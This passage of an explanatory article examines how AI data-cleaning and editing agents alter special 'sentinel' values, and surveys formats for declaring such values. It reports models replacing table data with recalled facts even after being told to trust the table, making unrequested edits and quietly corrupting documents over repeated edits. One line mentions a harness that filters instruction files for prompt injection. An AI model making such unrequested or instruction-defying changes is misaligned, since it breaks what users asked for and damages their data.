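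Each film appeared under its real title, a title with one vowel changed (*Takun*), and an invented one (*Drikel Jouiou*). The rest of the row stayed the same. No model can remember who directed *Drikel Jouiou*, so the invented titles serve as a control. The researchers also asked each model who had directed the real films and counted only the films whose director it knew.

The standard prompt asked the models to clean the rows and leave correct cells alone, but did not say whether the table or outside knowledge should take priority. A second prompt told them to favour evidence in the table over real-world knowledge. The first two columns of figures count cases where a model replaced the listed director with the real one. The last two count any change to the director of a film with an invented title.

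| Model | Real title, standard prompt | Real title, told to rely on the table | Invented title, standard prompt | Invented title, told to rely on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 (68%) | 12 (21%) | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 (98%) | 23 (40%) | 14 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 (100%) | 10 (18%) | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 (93%) | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 of 52 (13%) | 5 (10%) | 0 | 0 |
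| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 56 (32%) | 15 (27%) | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 of 55 (69%) | 35 (64%) | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37 of 53 (70%) | 32 (60%) | 0 | 0 |

The extra instruction cut rewrites by the four commercial models from 205 of 228 to 45, but those by the four downloadable models only from 100 of 216 to 87. GPT-6.1-Sol had the best result, going from 53 rewrites to none, though by the formula for a direct test its true rate could still be as high as 5.1 per cent. The uncertainty is larger than this figure suggests, because each prompt contained three films and a model's decisions within one answer are not independent.

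The standard-prompt figures are less serious than they look, because a person told to clean a film table might well correct a row that wrongly credits Kubrick with directing *Taken*. The rewrites under the second prompt are harder to justify, since that prompt specified which source to trust.

Sentinels have the same problem, though. Like the assigned directors, and unlike the valid spikes in Fadlallah's experiment, they are right only by agreement.

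The instruction also reduced edits unrelated to memory. Under the standard prompt, the commercial models changed 33 of 228 directors' names listed beside invented titles, and none of the new names was the film's real director. Under the second prompt, they changed four.

Weaker associations caused fewer rewrites. When the researchers listed hospitals and breweries under the wrong city, no model given the standard prompt restored the real city more than 4.2 per cent of the time for hospitals or 14.0 per cent for breweries. A model may be able to give a brewery's location when asked but not use that information while cleaning a table.

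DeepSeek restored the exact title of 91 per cent of the films whose title had one wrong vowel. Such repairs are usually good, but a model might similarly and wrongly change Db2's end date of 9999-12-30 to the much better-known 9999-12-31, which differs by one character. Nobody is known to have tested this.

The experiment did not include Claude or Gemini. It also can't show whether more reasoning or a document explaining the odd credits would have prevented the remaining rewrites.

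### How a benchmark came to reward wrong dates

A model can also make unrequested changes because a benchmark rewards them. Yang and colleagues examined Rayyan, a benchmark table of 1,000 biomedical articles. A cleaner gets credit when it changes a value in the dirty table to match the reference table.

In the audited copy, the two tables differ in 948 cells. Of these, 722 are dates, all written as month, day and year in the dirty table and as day, year and month in the reference. The date 1/1/13, meaning 1 January 2013, becomes 1/13/01, which an American reader would take for 13 January 2001. Some page numbers also changed, such as 70-6, which became "Jun-70". A spreadsheet program probably converted these values in the reference table, which is treated as clean.

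To check, the researchers looked up a sample of the articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They found matching titles for 44 of the sampled dates. The year in the dirty value matched PubMed's in 42 cases, while the year in the reference value differed from PubMed's in 43. The dataset doesn't document what the date refers to, so publication year is an imperfect test, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

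Precision here is the share of a cleaner's edits that produce the reference value, and recall is the share of cells differing from the reference that the cleaner changes to match it. Neither measure depends on whether the reference is true. If the reference value for 1/1/13 is 1/13/01, a cleaner that leaves the date alone is counted as missing an "error", and one that changes it to 1/13/01 is credited in both measures.

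TabClean, the system by Wang and colleagues in which a model writes a cleaning program, did well under this scoring. The scored rows had 808 differences from the reference. TabClean made 498 edits to these rows and got credit for 461, for a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.57 and an F1 of 0.71. But 434 of the 461 credited repairs, or 94 per cent, reproduced the date conversion. If the reference had kept the original dates, only 27 of the 498 edits would have been correct.

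TabClean's check against labelled rows can protect a sentinel, but it does not help if the labels contain the date conversion, because the program that scrambles dates will then score best.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored an F1 of 0.002 on the Rayyan dataset with no labelled rows to learn from. One of its edits changed a journal's identifying number from "Mar-22" to 0003-3022, the number listed in PubMed. The edit got no credit because the reference value is "22-Mar".

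The same rule would turn a sentinel of 12/31/99 into 31/99/12, which is not a date in any format, and this change would raise the score. Rayyan's reference also uses -1 for a missing volume or issue number where the dirty table has an empty cell, so a cleaner would earn credit for writing the same -1 that RADAR counts as an error.

Errors in a reference table can also lower a model's score for making a correct change. The hospital benchmark lists Helen Keller Memorial Hospital in Jefferson County, Alabama, but its city, Sheffield, is in Colbert County. Three of the commercial models corrected some of these county cells and lost points for it.

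### Twenty edits to the same document

The second experiment concerns damage that was neither requested nor scored as correct against a reference table. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on their DELEGATE-52 benchmark, which contains documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

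Measuring damage normally requires knowing what the edited document should look like. Laban and colleagues avoided this by writing instructions in pairs, where the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits an organisation's ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one in date order. If the model makes no errors, the merged ledger matches the original.

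Write *s* for the original document and *M*(*s*; *x*) for what the model returns when it applies instruction *x*. After one round trip the document is

*ŝ* = *M*(*M*(*s*; *forward*); *back*),

and the score is its similarity to *s*, from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, each in a new session with no memory of the earlier ones. The model also received several related but irrelevant documents, as it might in an office.

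Each field has its own measure of similarity. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40 per cent of the score, and the tips make up 20 per cent. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g does not lower the score, but writing 800 g does.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a sudden large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
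| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost an average of about 25 per cent of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Short trials predict the result poorly, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

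GPT-5.4 kept 71.5 per cent of its documents, but would have kept 56 per cent if every round trip had done as much proportional damage as the first. The damage slowed probably in part because most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions and the model began to repeat edits. When Laban and colleagues used one pair for all ten round trips, the final scores of four GPT models were about 20 points higher than with varied edits. The losses still continued, and after 100 edits GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7 per cent.

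Most of the damage came in a few large steps. Losses of at least 10 points in a single round trip made up more than 80 per cent of the total for every model, and the last column of the table counts the runs in which they occurred. A document can therefore remain intact through several edits and then lose a fifth of its content in the next, so a user who checks only the first few results may miss the loss.

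The weakest models mostly deleted content. With the Claude models, deletion explained only 22 to 27 per cent of the loss, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Counting rows before and after an edit would catch deletions but miss these errors.

Four GPT models did worse when the researchers gave them a simple set of tools for reading files, writing files and running Python. Their scores fell by 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell by 3. Running code lets a model edit a file without copying it all out, which should reduce damage, but the models often wrote out the files themselves anyway. GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for 45 per cent of its edits, and GPT-4.1 for 10 per cent.

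This result applies poorly to data cleaning because DELEGATE-52 excludes tasks that a short program can finish, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and much of a cleaning agent's work on tables consists of such tasks.

GPT-5.4 also edited five kinds of file at six file lengths, with no irrelevant documents. After two edits, it scored 7 points lower on files of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) than on files of about 1,000. After 20 edits, it scored 59.9 on the longer files and 91.4 on the shorter ones. Even 10,000 tokens is small for a table in a company database.

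The damage also depends on the type of content. In single round trips by GPT-5.2, repetitive and numeric documents were damaged somewhat less than prose. Python code was damaged least, with 17 of the 19 models preserving at least 98 per cent of it after 20 edits. This is encouraging for leap-day fixtures, many of which are single lines in test files.

Laban and colleagues require a score of at least 98 per cent before they call a model ready for a field. That standard is loose for sentinels. A history table with 200 rows and five columns has 1,000 cells, and if the measure weights them equally, a model could ruin the end dates of 20 current customers and still pass.

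Round trips can also hide a change. If a model turned 9999-12-31 into null on the way out and back into 9999-12-31 on the return, the test would show no loss, but anyone who used the file in between would have found no current customers. In about one step in six, the models carried out only part of the instruction. Partial edits are easier to undo, so the scores may be a little too high.

### Later results

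*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up from Microsoft Research, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34 per cent, and at under 1 per cent for Python. It also points out that commercial products add checks, specialised tools and human review that the experiment left out. This is a fair reason not to read the 25 per cent figure as a forecast for any particular product, but Microsoft Research did not publish a comparison showing how much those additions help.

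No rerun of DELEGATE-52 on newer models is known. The best systems of December 2026 would very likely do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Other benchmarks have tested some models released after the experiment, but not the strongest current ones.

*DocOps* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 passed 72.5 per cent of tasks that needed a small local edit but only 23.7 per cent of those that involved a whole workflow. The fall resembles the one in DELEGATE-52, but a *DocOps* task can fail because the model left it unfinished, without damaging anything.

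*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) uses 170 office tasks, each of which lists both what must change and what must stay untouched. Three agent products produced 510 results. At least 92 per cent were valid files, but none met every condition. In one type of failure, the agent wrote the right new value into a cell but destroyed the formula that should have calculated it. The conditions are strict, and a person might have accepted some files that the automatic check rejected.

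In tests with Word documents, *WordInferBench* (2026) found that agents changed text, formatting and structure outside the part they were supposed to edit. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured unnecessary changes in bug fixes where the smallest sufficient repair was known. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting fixed 82 per cent of the bugs, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. Developers can evidently influence the size of an agent's edits without giving up much accuracy.

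### What this means for 9999-12-31

Neither the director test's 68 to 100 per cent nor DELEGATE-52's 25 per cent estimates how often an agent would alter a sentinel. The two mechanisms would also lead to altered sentinels in different ways.

An agent might even leave 9999-12-31 unchanged because it remembers that well-known marker, but it would not remember a code that one company invented. Unlike with *Taken*, the agent also has no true value to recall and substitute, because a running contract has no end date.

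Agents are most likely to replace a sentinel with a recalled fact when the record is about a well-known person or thing. Suppose a publisher's database has 1900-01-01 as the birth date of a famous author who asked the firm not to store the real one. An agent may fill in the real date from its training data, which would be accurate but against the author's wishes. Most business records concern people and contracts that don't appear in training data, so this should be uncommon, as the low rates for hospital and brewery cities also suggest.

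Accumulated damage comes from copying errors a model makes when it writes out a file again, regardless of what the values mean. An agent that changes one column with a database command or a short script will therefore rarely damage the others this way. The risk is greater for tables pasted into a chat and small data files that an agent rewrites whole. A repeated value like 9999-12-31 is probably easier to copy than a column of unique dates, if the finding about repetitive documents holds for single cells.

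A cleaning rule tends to change every 9999-12-31 in a column, but a copying mistake might change just one of them to 9999-12-13. An equality test for the original date would then miss one customer among thousands, which is much harder to notice than the count of zero it would return if every date had changed.

An instruction to trust the table prevented most of the deliberate changes by the better models. There is little reason to expect it to prevent copying mistakes, because they aren't deliberate, although neither experiment tested this. Using shorter files and rewriting them less often should reduce copying mistakes.

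Damage to a single value can also lead to damage across the whole column. Once a column contains both 9999-12-31 and 9999-12-13, the next agent to clean it has real evidence of a typing error and may correct it with a rule that applies to every row.

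## Declaring special values so that an agent can read them

Instructing the commercial models to trust the table prevented most of their rewrites in the director test, but that instruction also applies to real errors. A team that wants an agent to fix the errors and keep the sentinels has to identify the sentinels. It can do this in a *declaration*, a machine-readable statement of what a special value means and what an agent may do with it.

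### What a declaration has to contain

The declaration must give the exact stored value. Db2 marks current rows with the end date 9999-12-30, and an agent told only that "the year 9999 means still current" could still change the 30 to 31. The declaration must also name the column, because a -1 that is a special value in one column may be an ordinary number in another.

After stating what the value means, the declaration lists the programs and people that rely on it. An agent cannot work this out from the table, but it can use the list to see which programs to test and which people to ask.

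The permitted treatment needs two entries, one for analysis and one for the source table, because the two treatments often differ. An analyst should leave a -1 out of an average, but the -1 should stay in the database. If the declaration has only the word "missing", an agent could reasonably treat the value as missing in both places.

Unusual values with no agreed meaning don't need an entry. Rosa Delgado's birthday on 29 February is simply her birthday.

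### A declaration for four customers

Four rows from the invented customer table contain an end date, an unknown-date code, a numeric code and a test record.

| id | name | birth_date | household_size | contract_end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Amina Yusuf | 1984-06-17 | 3 | 9999-12-31 |
| 1042 | Piet Janssen | 1900-01-01 | 2 | 2025-03-31 |
| 1043 | Rosa Delgado | 1996-02-29 | -1 | 9999-12-31 |
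| 1044 | Test Account | 1990-01-01 | 1 | 9999-12-31 |

The declaration below uses Table Schema, a format for describing the columns of a table in a separate file.

```json
{"fields": [
  {"name": "id", "type": "integer",
   "specialValues": [{
     "value": "1044",
     "meaning": "Test account. The whole row is a placeholder.",
     "usedBy": ["nightly order check"],
     "inAnalysis": "Leave the row out.",
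     "atSource": "Keep every cell. Do not merge or delete the row.",
     "owner": "ordering team", "reviewed": "2026-12-01"}]},

  {"name": "name", "type": "string"},

  {"name": "birth_date", "type": "date",
   "missingValues": ["", "1900-01-01"],
   "specialValues": [{
     "value": "1900-01-01",
     "meaning": "Date of birth not recorded.",
     "usedBy": ["sign-up program", "birthday mailing"],
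     "inAnalysis": "Treat as missing.",
     "atSource": "Keep until the customer supplies the real date.",
     "owner": "customer records", "reviewed": "2026-12-01"}]},

  {"name": "household_size", "type": "integer",
   "missingValues": ["", "-1"],
   "specialValues": [{
     "value": "-1",
     "meaning": "Customer declined to answer.",
     "usedBy": ["yearly customer survey"],
     "inAnalysis": "Leave out of averages. Count as a refusal.",
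     "atSource": "Keep. Do not estimate a size.",
     "owner": "customer records", "reviewed": "2026-12-01"}]},

  {"name": "contract_end", "type": "date",
   "specialValues": [{
     "value": "9999-12-31",
     "meaning": "Contract still running.",
     "usedBy": ["billing", "count of current customers"],
     "inAnalysis": "Keep in date comparisons. Leave out of average length.",
     "atSource": "Keep until the contract ends, then enter the real date.",
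     "owner": "billing", "reviewed": "2026-12-01"}]}
]}
```

The property *specialValues* and everything inside it are invented for this example. *Table Schema* (Pollock, Walsh and colleagues) allows a column's description to contain any number of extra properties, so the file is valid. But no existing program will act on the extra entries, so they work only if an agent reads them.

The standard property *missingValues* lists 1900-01-01 and -1 but not 9999-12-31, because a program that read that end date as missing would lose the current customers. A column's own list replaces the general one, so the empty text "" appears in both. If the column's list left it out, a program would stop treating empty cells in that column as missing.

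Table Schema describes columns, not rows, so the test account's entry is attached to its id. This works for a handful of records, but a company with hundreds of test accounts would do better to add a column that marks them.

Two of the entries under *atSource* state when the value may change, because a ban on changing 9999-12-31 would stop the billing program from ending a contract.

### Formats that mark a value as missing

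Most existing formats have a standard way to mark a value as missing, and none for asking that it stay in the file. Table Schema's *missingValues* can include a label for each code:

```json
"missingValues": [
  {"value": "", "label": "OMITTED"},
  {"value": "-99", "label": "REFUSED"}
]
```

Version 2.0 of Data Package, the wider standard that includes Table Schema, introduced the labels on 26 June 2024, according to its change log (Data Package, 2024). The codes are always text, even in a column of numbers, so that a program can recognise them before it converts anything. This helps with dates that a library would otherwise destroy on loading.

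A program that follows the standard may turn all the codes into null, keep them among the data, or put them in a separate column. The first option is risky if the program later saves the file. Write *L* for the loading step. With the two codes above,

*L*("") = *L*("-99") = null,

so no rule for saving can restore both. An agent could load the table, fix a misspelt city and save the file, and every refusal would be gone although the agent never decided to clean that column.

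Table Schema's closest equivalent to "keep this" is the column type *any*. Pollock and colleagues require programs to take the values in such a column as they are, without processing them. This rule covers how a program reads the file and doesn't address whether an agent may edit it. Giving a date column the type *any* also removes its date checks.

A "keep" property could still become standard. Frictionless Data's *Patterns* collects extensions that users of these formats have tried, and describes widely adopted ones as candidates for the specification. Separate missing-value lists for each column were once on that page and are now in Table Schema.

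CSV on the Web, from the web standards body W3C, does the same job with a property called *null*:

```json
{"name": "household_size", "datatype": "integer",
 "null": ["", "-1"]}
```

Under the definition in the documentation of RDFLib, a Python library, a cell's value is null if its text equals one of the listed strings. Tennison (2014), who worked on the standard, mentioned real files that use "-" or "999" this way. The property has no labels for the strings, so it doesn't distinguish a refusal from an omission. A team can use a note to give the reason for a special value and request that it be kept. The standard allows such notes but doesn't give them a fixed meaning.

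The limits a team declares for a column have to allow its sentinels. W3C's *tabular metadata* lets a file set the earliest and latest valid dates. If someone sets the latest contract end to 2100-12-31 but running contracts use a later sentinel date, every running contract becomes invalid, and an agent that "repairs" them will be following the declaration.

### Climate data and the order of operations

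Climate researchers often store measurements in netCDF, a file format for large grids of numbers, and describe them by the CF Conventions. A description of air temperatures could look like this:

```
short temperature(time) ;
  temperature:_FillValue = -9999s ;
  temperature:valid_range = -9000s, 6000s ;
  temperature:scale_factor = 0.01f ;
byte temperature_status(time) ;
  temperature_status:flag_values = 0b, 1b, 2b ;
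  temperature_status:flag_meanings = "measured sensor_off rejected" ;
```

To save space, the file stores temperatures in hundredths of a degree, and a program multiplies each number by 0.01. Multiplying the fill value, -9999, would give -99.99 °C, which could be mistaken for a reading from the upper atmosphere. Under the CF Conventions, programs should therefore check for missing values first and leave them untransformed. Unlike a list of codes, this rule specifies how to treat missing values, but it covers arithmetic and not edits to the file.

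Since version 2.4, the netCDF guidelines have treated everything outside the valid range as missing, so a second code such as -9998 for "sensor off" would lose its separate meaning. Some instruments need more than one code. Vaisala's *Missing data and special cases*, from the guide to a cloud-height instrument, describes variables with both a fill value and another value with a special meaning. Most software hides the fill value but displays the other one.

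NASA recommends a single fill value for each variable and a second variable that records why values are missing, as in the example. It also advises against using zero as a fill value, because it looks too much like a measurement. NASA's *Avoid Use of the missing_value Attribute* states that new products should not use that older attribute, but products already published may keep it.

A research group could add its own attribute called *keep*. The CF Conventions permit this but advise programs to ignore attributes they do not recognise.

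### Health records: absent data and test data

FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records from the organisation HL7, makes many sentinels unnecessary. A hospital can leave out a birth date and attach a reason instead. (The web addresses in this example and the next are shortened.)

```json
"_birthDate": {
  "extension": [{"url": ".../data-absent-reason",
                 "valueCode": "asked-declined"}]
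}
```

Other codes include *unknown*, *not-applicable* and *masked*. *Masked* means that the information exists but the sender is withholding it, so it would suit the famous author who did not want a publisher to store the real date. Unlike a null, it gives an agent a reason not to fill the gap from memory.

For invented patients, FHIR has a tag called HTEST that belongs to a single record and travels with it. HL7's *Data Access Policies* includes an invented doctor whose record carries it:

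```json
"meta": {
  "security": [{"system": ".../v3-ActReason", "code": "HTEST"}]
}
```

HL7's *security labels* defines the HTEST tag as marking a record that someone created to test an application and is not real production data. The definition in the underlying code list is less helpful to hospitals that test in the live system, because it refers to tests "outside of a production or operational system environment", as quoted in *test data in production* (2023). The same article nevertheless recommends HTEST for live servers, where developers need harmless records to check that their software has reached the right server and can log in. An agent that read only the code list's definition could conclude that an HTEST record in a live system was there by mistake.

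Software vendors also put the HTEST tag in different places. HL7's example has it under *security*, as does the example Moehrke (2020) posted in *Marking Test Data* for developers working on Covid-19. *Metadata tags*, from Health Gorilla, a company that exchanges medical records, puts it under *tag*. An agent that searches only one of these fields will mistake some test patients for real ones. Health Gorilla's tags stay on a record through every update unless someone removes them.

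The FHIR label HTEST identifies a test record but includes no instruction to preserve it. Another FHIR label does carry an instruction, for the recipient to delete all copies after use. A hospital using HTEST has to state separately whether an agent may merge, edit or delete the record.

HL7's *FHIR 10580*, a request to add guidance on test data, notes that labelling a record as test data may defeat the test. Some hospitals, for example, must mark a test patient as real before an order will reach an outside laboratory. The request suggests an obviously artificial patient as another option, such as one with a US Social Security number beginning 666, which the government never issues.

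### Named constants, dbt and data contracts

A named constant puts the meaning in the code that uses the value. In Teradata, a programmer can write

```sql
WHERE END(validity) IS UNTIL_CHANGED
```

instead of comparing the end of a period with 9999-12-31. Programmers can do the same in other languages by defining a constant such as STILL_CURRENT once and using it everywhere. An agent that reads the code will then see the meaning. An agent that receives only the exported table will see a date.

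dbt, the program for building warehouse tables, accepts free-form metadata for each column:

```yaml
columns:
  - name: contract_end
    description: "9999-12-31 = contract still running. Keep."
    config:
      meta:
        special_value: "9999-12-31"
        at_source: "keep until the contract ends"
    data_tests:
      - not_null
```

dbt can copy the description into the database as a comment on the column, but it does not copy the *meta* entries. The word "Keep" is in the description for that reason.

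A data contract is an agreement between the team that produces a table and the teams that use it, usually written as a file that programs can check. It is a good place to declare special values because it already names an owner and sets quality rules. The Open Data Contract Standard, for example, allows custom properties, which could hold the declaration. But a contract's quality rules can also conflict with a sentinel. A rule that requires every customer to be under 120 needs an exception for the placeholder birth date 1900-01-01.

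| Mechanism | Does it mark a value as missing? | Where a team can write "keep this" |
|---|---|---|
| Table Schema, *missingValues* | Yes, with an optional label | An extra property |
| CSV on the Web, *null* | Yes | A note |
| CF, *_FillValue* | Yes, with reasons in a second variable | An extra attribute |
| FHIR, reason for absent data | Yes, with no stand-in value | An extension |
| FHIR, HTEST | No, it marks a record as test data | A separate rule |
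| Teradata, UNTIL_CHANGED | No, it names the value | A comment in the code |
| dbt metadata or data contract | Only if the team adds an entry | The description or custom properties |

Every entry in the last column is either free text or something a team invented. No standard program will enforce these entries, so an agent has to understand them as language.

### Declaring fixtures

Test data usually needs less machinery, because programmers can put the explanation beside the value. A factory, a function that builds objects for tests, can also carry the reason in its name:

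```python
def subscription_starting_on_leap_day():
    # Keep 29 February. With 28 February the test
    # passes even if the renewal rule is wrong.
    return Subscription(start=date(2024, 2, 29))
```

An agent that edits the date will see the comment, and an agent that works on another test will see the factory's name there even if it never opens the factory. Many golden files are in JSON, which has no syntax for comments, but a file name such as *renewal_on_leap_day.json* can give some of the same information.

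A reserved range lets the value itself show that it is special, as with NHS numbers beginning 999. This protects the value only if the agent knows the range. For example, a program that rejects every Social Security number beginning 666 is correct for real people, but it will also flag every test patient who has such a number.

For rules that apply to a whole project, many programmers now use an instruction file, most often called AGENTS.md. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, describe it as a README for coding agents and cite a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with such a file. An entry for the subscription and time-zone tests could read:

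```
Test data
- Keep 29 February in the subscription tests. The renewal
  rule treats that day differently.
- Keep the offset +05:45. It catches code that can only
  store half hours.
- If a test with one of these values fails, fix the code.
  If you think the value is wrong, stop and ask.
```

Each of the first two rules includes a reason, which is unusual. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of rule files in which 74 per cent of the directives included none. A reason is useful because a failing test already gives the agent grounds to change the date. It also helps the agent recognise fixtures that serve the same purpose but are not mentioned in the file.

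### How the declaration reaches the agent

A declaration can protect special values only if the agent receives it. Coding agents load instruction files automatically, but *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven of them, found that they load these files differently, in several ways that matter for fixtures.

Mistral Vibe puts the top-level AGENTS.md in the model's prompt at the start. It adds a subfolder's AGENTS.md only when the agent uses its reading tool on something in that folder, and OpenCode works similarly. If the rule about leap days is in the AGENTS.md in the *tests* folder, an agent that changes all the dates there with a single shell command may never load it, so the top-level file is safer for such a rule.

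Another agent, Hermes, searches for instruction files in a fixed order and uses only the first kind it finds. If a project has both a HERMES.md and an AGENTS.md, Hermes doesn't read the rules in AGENTS.md. It also scans each file for signs of prompt injection, text that tries to hijack a model, and blocks the whole file if it finds any. A badly phrased rule such as "ignore all requests to clean these dates" might trigger that filter and keep Hermes from reading any of the file's other rules.

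With databases, the agent usually has to ask. A team can attach a comment to the column:

```sql
COMMENT ON COLUMN customer.contract_end IS
  '9999-12-31 = contract still running. Keep at source.';
```

In PostgreSQL, an agent that lists columns through the standard information schema gets their names and types but needs another query to get their comments. MySQL includes the comments in the same list. Exporting a table from either database to a CSV file drops the comments.

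Larger companies often have a data catalogue, a searchable inventory of tables with descriptions and owners. It can hold much longer declarations than a column comment, but it only helps if the agent has access to it and consults it. The most reliable method is to put the declarations in the prompt. The program that starts a cleaning job can fetch them for the tables being cleaned and insert them before the model receives any data. In a system like TabClean, where the model receives a profile instead of the rows, the entry for a frequent value could read "9999-12-31, three rows of four, contract still running, keep".

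### Whether models follow documented conventions

No known experiment has tested whether a declaration stops an agent from altering a sentinel. Among coding studies, those of instruction files come closest. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects with developer-written instruction files, and on 300 tasks from better-known projects without them. They compared runs with no instruction file, runs with a model-generated file and, for the first set of tasks, runs with the developers' file.

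The agents generally followed the instructions in the files. They used the package tool *uv* 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times if it didn't. For project-specific tools, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. Projects that mention a tool are also more likely to need it, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of more than 50.

The files did not make the agents significantly better at their tasks. Developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 per cent, which could be due to chance, and increased cost by up to 19 per cent. Generated files slightly lowered the success rate and increased cost by 20 to 23 per cent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested three ways of supplying the developers' file to two agents on 12 tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists both studies as null or conflicting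 results.

These results are weak evidence against declarations, because task success is the wrong measure for them. An agent that always obeyed the rule to keep 29 February would fix no more bugs than before. The benefit would appear only when a later fault in the renewal code made the test fail. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend the files for conventions that an agent could not learn elsewhere in the project. Their experiment leaves open whether agents would obey a rule like the one about 29 February, since using a named tool is easier than leaving a value alone when changing it would make a test pass.

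The most relevant test for data is *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025), which gave models more than 450 questions based on work at the payments company Adyen. The models received tables, a Python tool and a manual. One table has over 1,000 rules for card fees. The manual gives null an unusual meaning in this table, where a rule with null in a field applies to every possible value of that field.

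The first rule in the table has null for the capture delay, the time between authorising a payment and collecting it. According to *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?* (2025), which reproduces part of the manual, the field has five possible values, among them "immediate" and "manual". If a cleaning agent filled the null with "manual", the rule would stop applying to merchants with any of the other four values, and the company would calculate the wrong fees.

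Egg and colleagues published one full attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find all the fees that applied to a shop on a certain day. The model read the manual first, and its code correctly treated a null or an empty list as "applies to all" in the fields it checked. But the code ignored the conditions that depend on the shop's monthly fraud level and sales volume, so its list of 32 fees included some that did not apply.

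This fits their general finding that models did well with rules the manual stated explicitly and much worse with rules that were only implied or had to be combined. Some models started calculating before they had read the relevant part of the manual. Egg and colleagues call these observations preliminary. The best model answered 76 per cent of the easy questions and 15 per cent of the hard ones correctly. However, the models date from early 2025, and current ones would very likely do much better. The 378 hard questions are also variations on only 23, so a model that misunderstands one rule can get many of them wrong.

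The survey experiment by Nixon and colleagues used detailed and brief instructions. The detailed version explained how to derive each variable, including how to code different kinds of missing answer. The brief one named only the variables and their categories. With gpt-oss-20b, the model in Fadlallah's experiment, the share of correct variables fell from 79.3 per cent with the detailed version to 63.1 per cent with the brief one, and no other model did better with the brief version.

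Missing-value codes were only part of the cause, since Gemma 4 31B still fell from 94.4 to 76.5 per cent when the comparison left out missing data. Some of its "wrong" variables may have been reasonable choices that differed from the researchers'. Still, the result is a reason to write out the permitted treatment in full, as under *inAnalysis* and *atSource*, rather than use a short label that leaves the model to work it out.

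### Out-of-date and mistaken declarations

Documentation goes out of date, and an agent may trust an old declaration over its own guess. When MariaDB moved its marker for current rows from 2038 to 2106, any declaration that named the old value became wrong with the upgrade. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* notes that the same problem in instruction files is called context rot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a library of agent skills whose README gave three different counts of the library's contents.

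A declaration is easier to keep current than ordinary prose because a program can compare it with the data. For example, a nightly job can count the rows that hold each declared value. If the count for 9999-12-31 drops to zero, either the convention has changed or somebody has cleaned the column, and the owner should know in either case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes another safeguard, in which a document stores a fingerprint of its source so that a program can detect when the source has changed. Neither method detects a change in a value's meaning, such as when the company adds older records of people who really were born on 1 January 1900.

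A declaration can also preserve errors. Some of the -1s in a survey may be typing mistakes, and an agent told to keep every -1 will keep those too. If another column records who refused to answer, the declaration can add a condition, such as "only if *refused* is yes", so that the agent can flag the other -1s.

Deliberate misuse is harder to rule out. W3C warns that metadata from a third party can exclude rows and lead programs to misinterpret a table. An employee who set up a fraudulent account could declare it a test account, and every report that uses the declaration would omit the account. Changes to declarations therefore need the same review as changes to code.

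### Too many declarations, or none

An agent needs only the entries for the tables it cleans, and the program that starts the job can select them by table name. A job that cleans the customer table needs four entries like those above, or about 600 tokens at roughly 150 tokens each. A company database can have thousands of columns, and entries for 2,000 special values would take about 300,000 tokens, which may be more than a model can read at once. Even a prompt that fits may be too long for the model to use well. Nixon and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.75) between the length of a task's prompt and the models' success, although the long prompts also described the most complicated variables.

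In old systems, the people who chose the codes may have left without writing down what they mean. Models can't reliably work out the meanings from general knowledge. *Mind the Data Gap* (2024) found that models were considerably worse at identifying what a column contained in a company's data than in a public collection. It tested older models, but private codes are still unfamiliar to newer ones.

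The programs that read a table are a better source of information about its special values than the manual. If a payroll query contains the condition *end_date* = '9999-12-31', that date has a function even if the manual doesn't mention it. An agent can search queries, scripts and old reports for such conditions and draft a declaration from them. In an unfamiliar database, this is a safer first task than cleaning the data.

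The draft has to show which entries are guesses. The story that COBOL replaces missing dates with 20 May 1875 spread because people repeated a guess as a fact, and a declaration would give such a guess more authority. Whoever drafts an entry for a suspected sentinel should therefore cite the query or report it came from, and use the *atSource* line to ask agents to leave the value alone until the owner has confirmed or rejected it.

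## Checks and limits on what an agent may change

Teams can also add safeguards that work even when an agent ignores a declaration or never receives it. Some safeguards compare the table before and after cleaning, and others block certain edits.

### Ten thousand end dates

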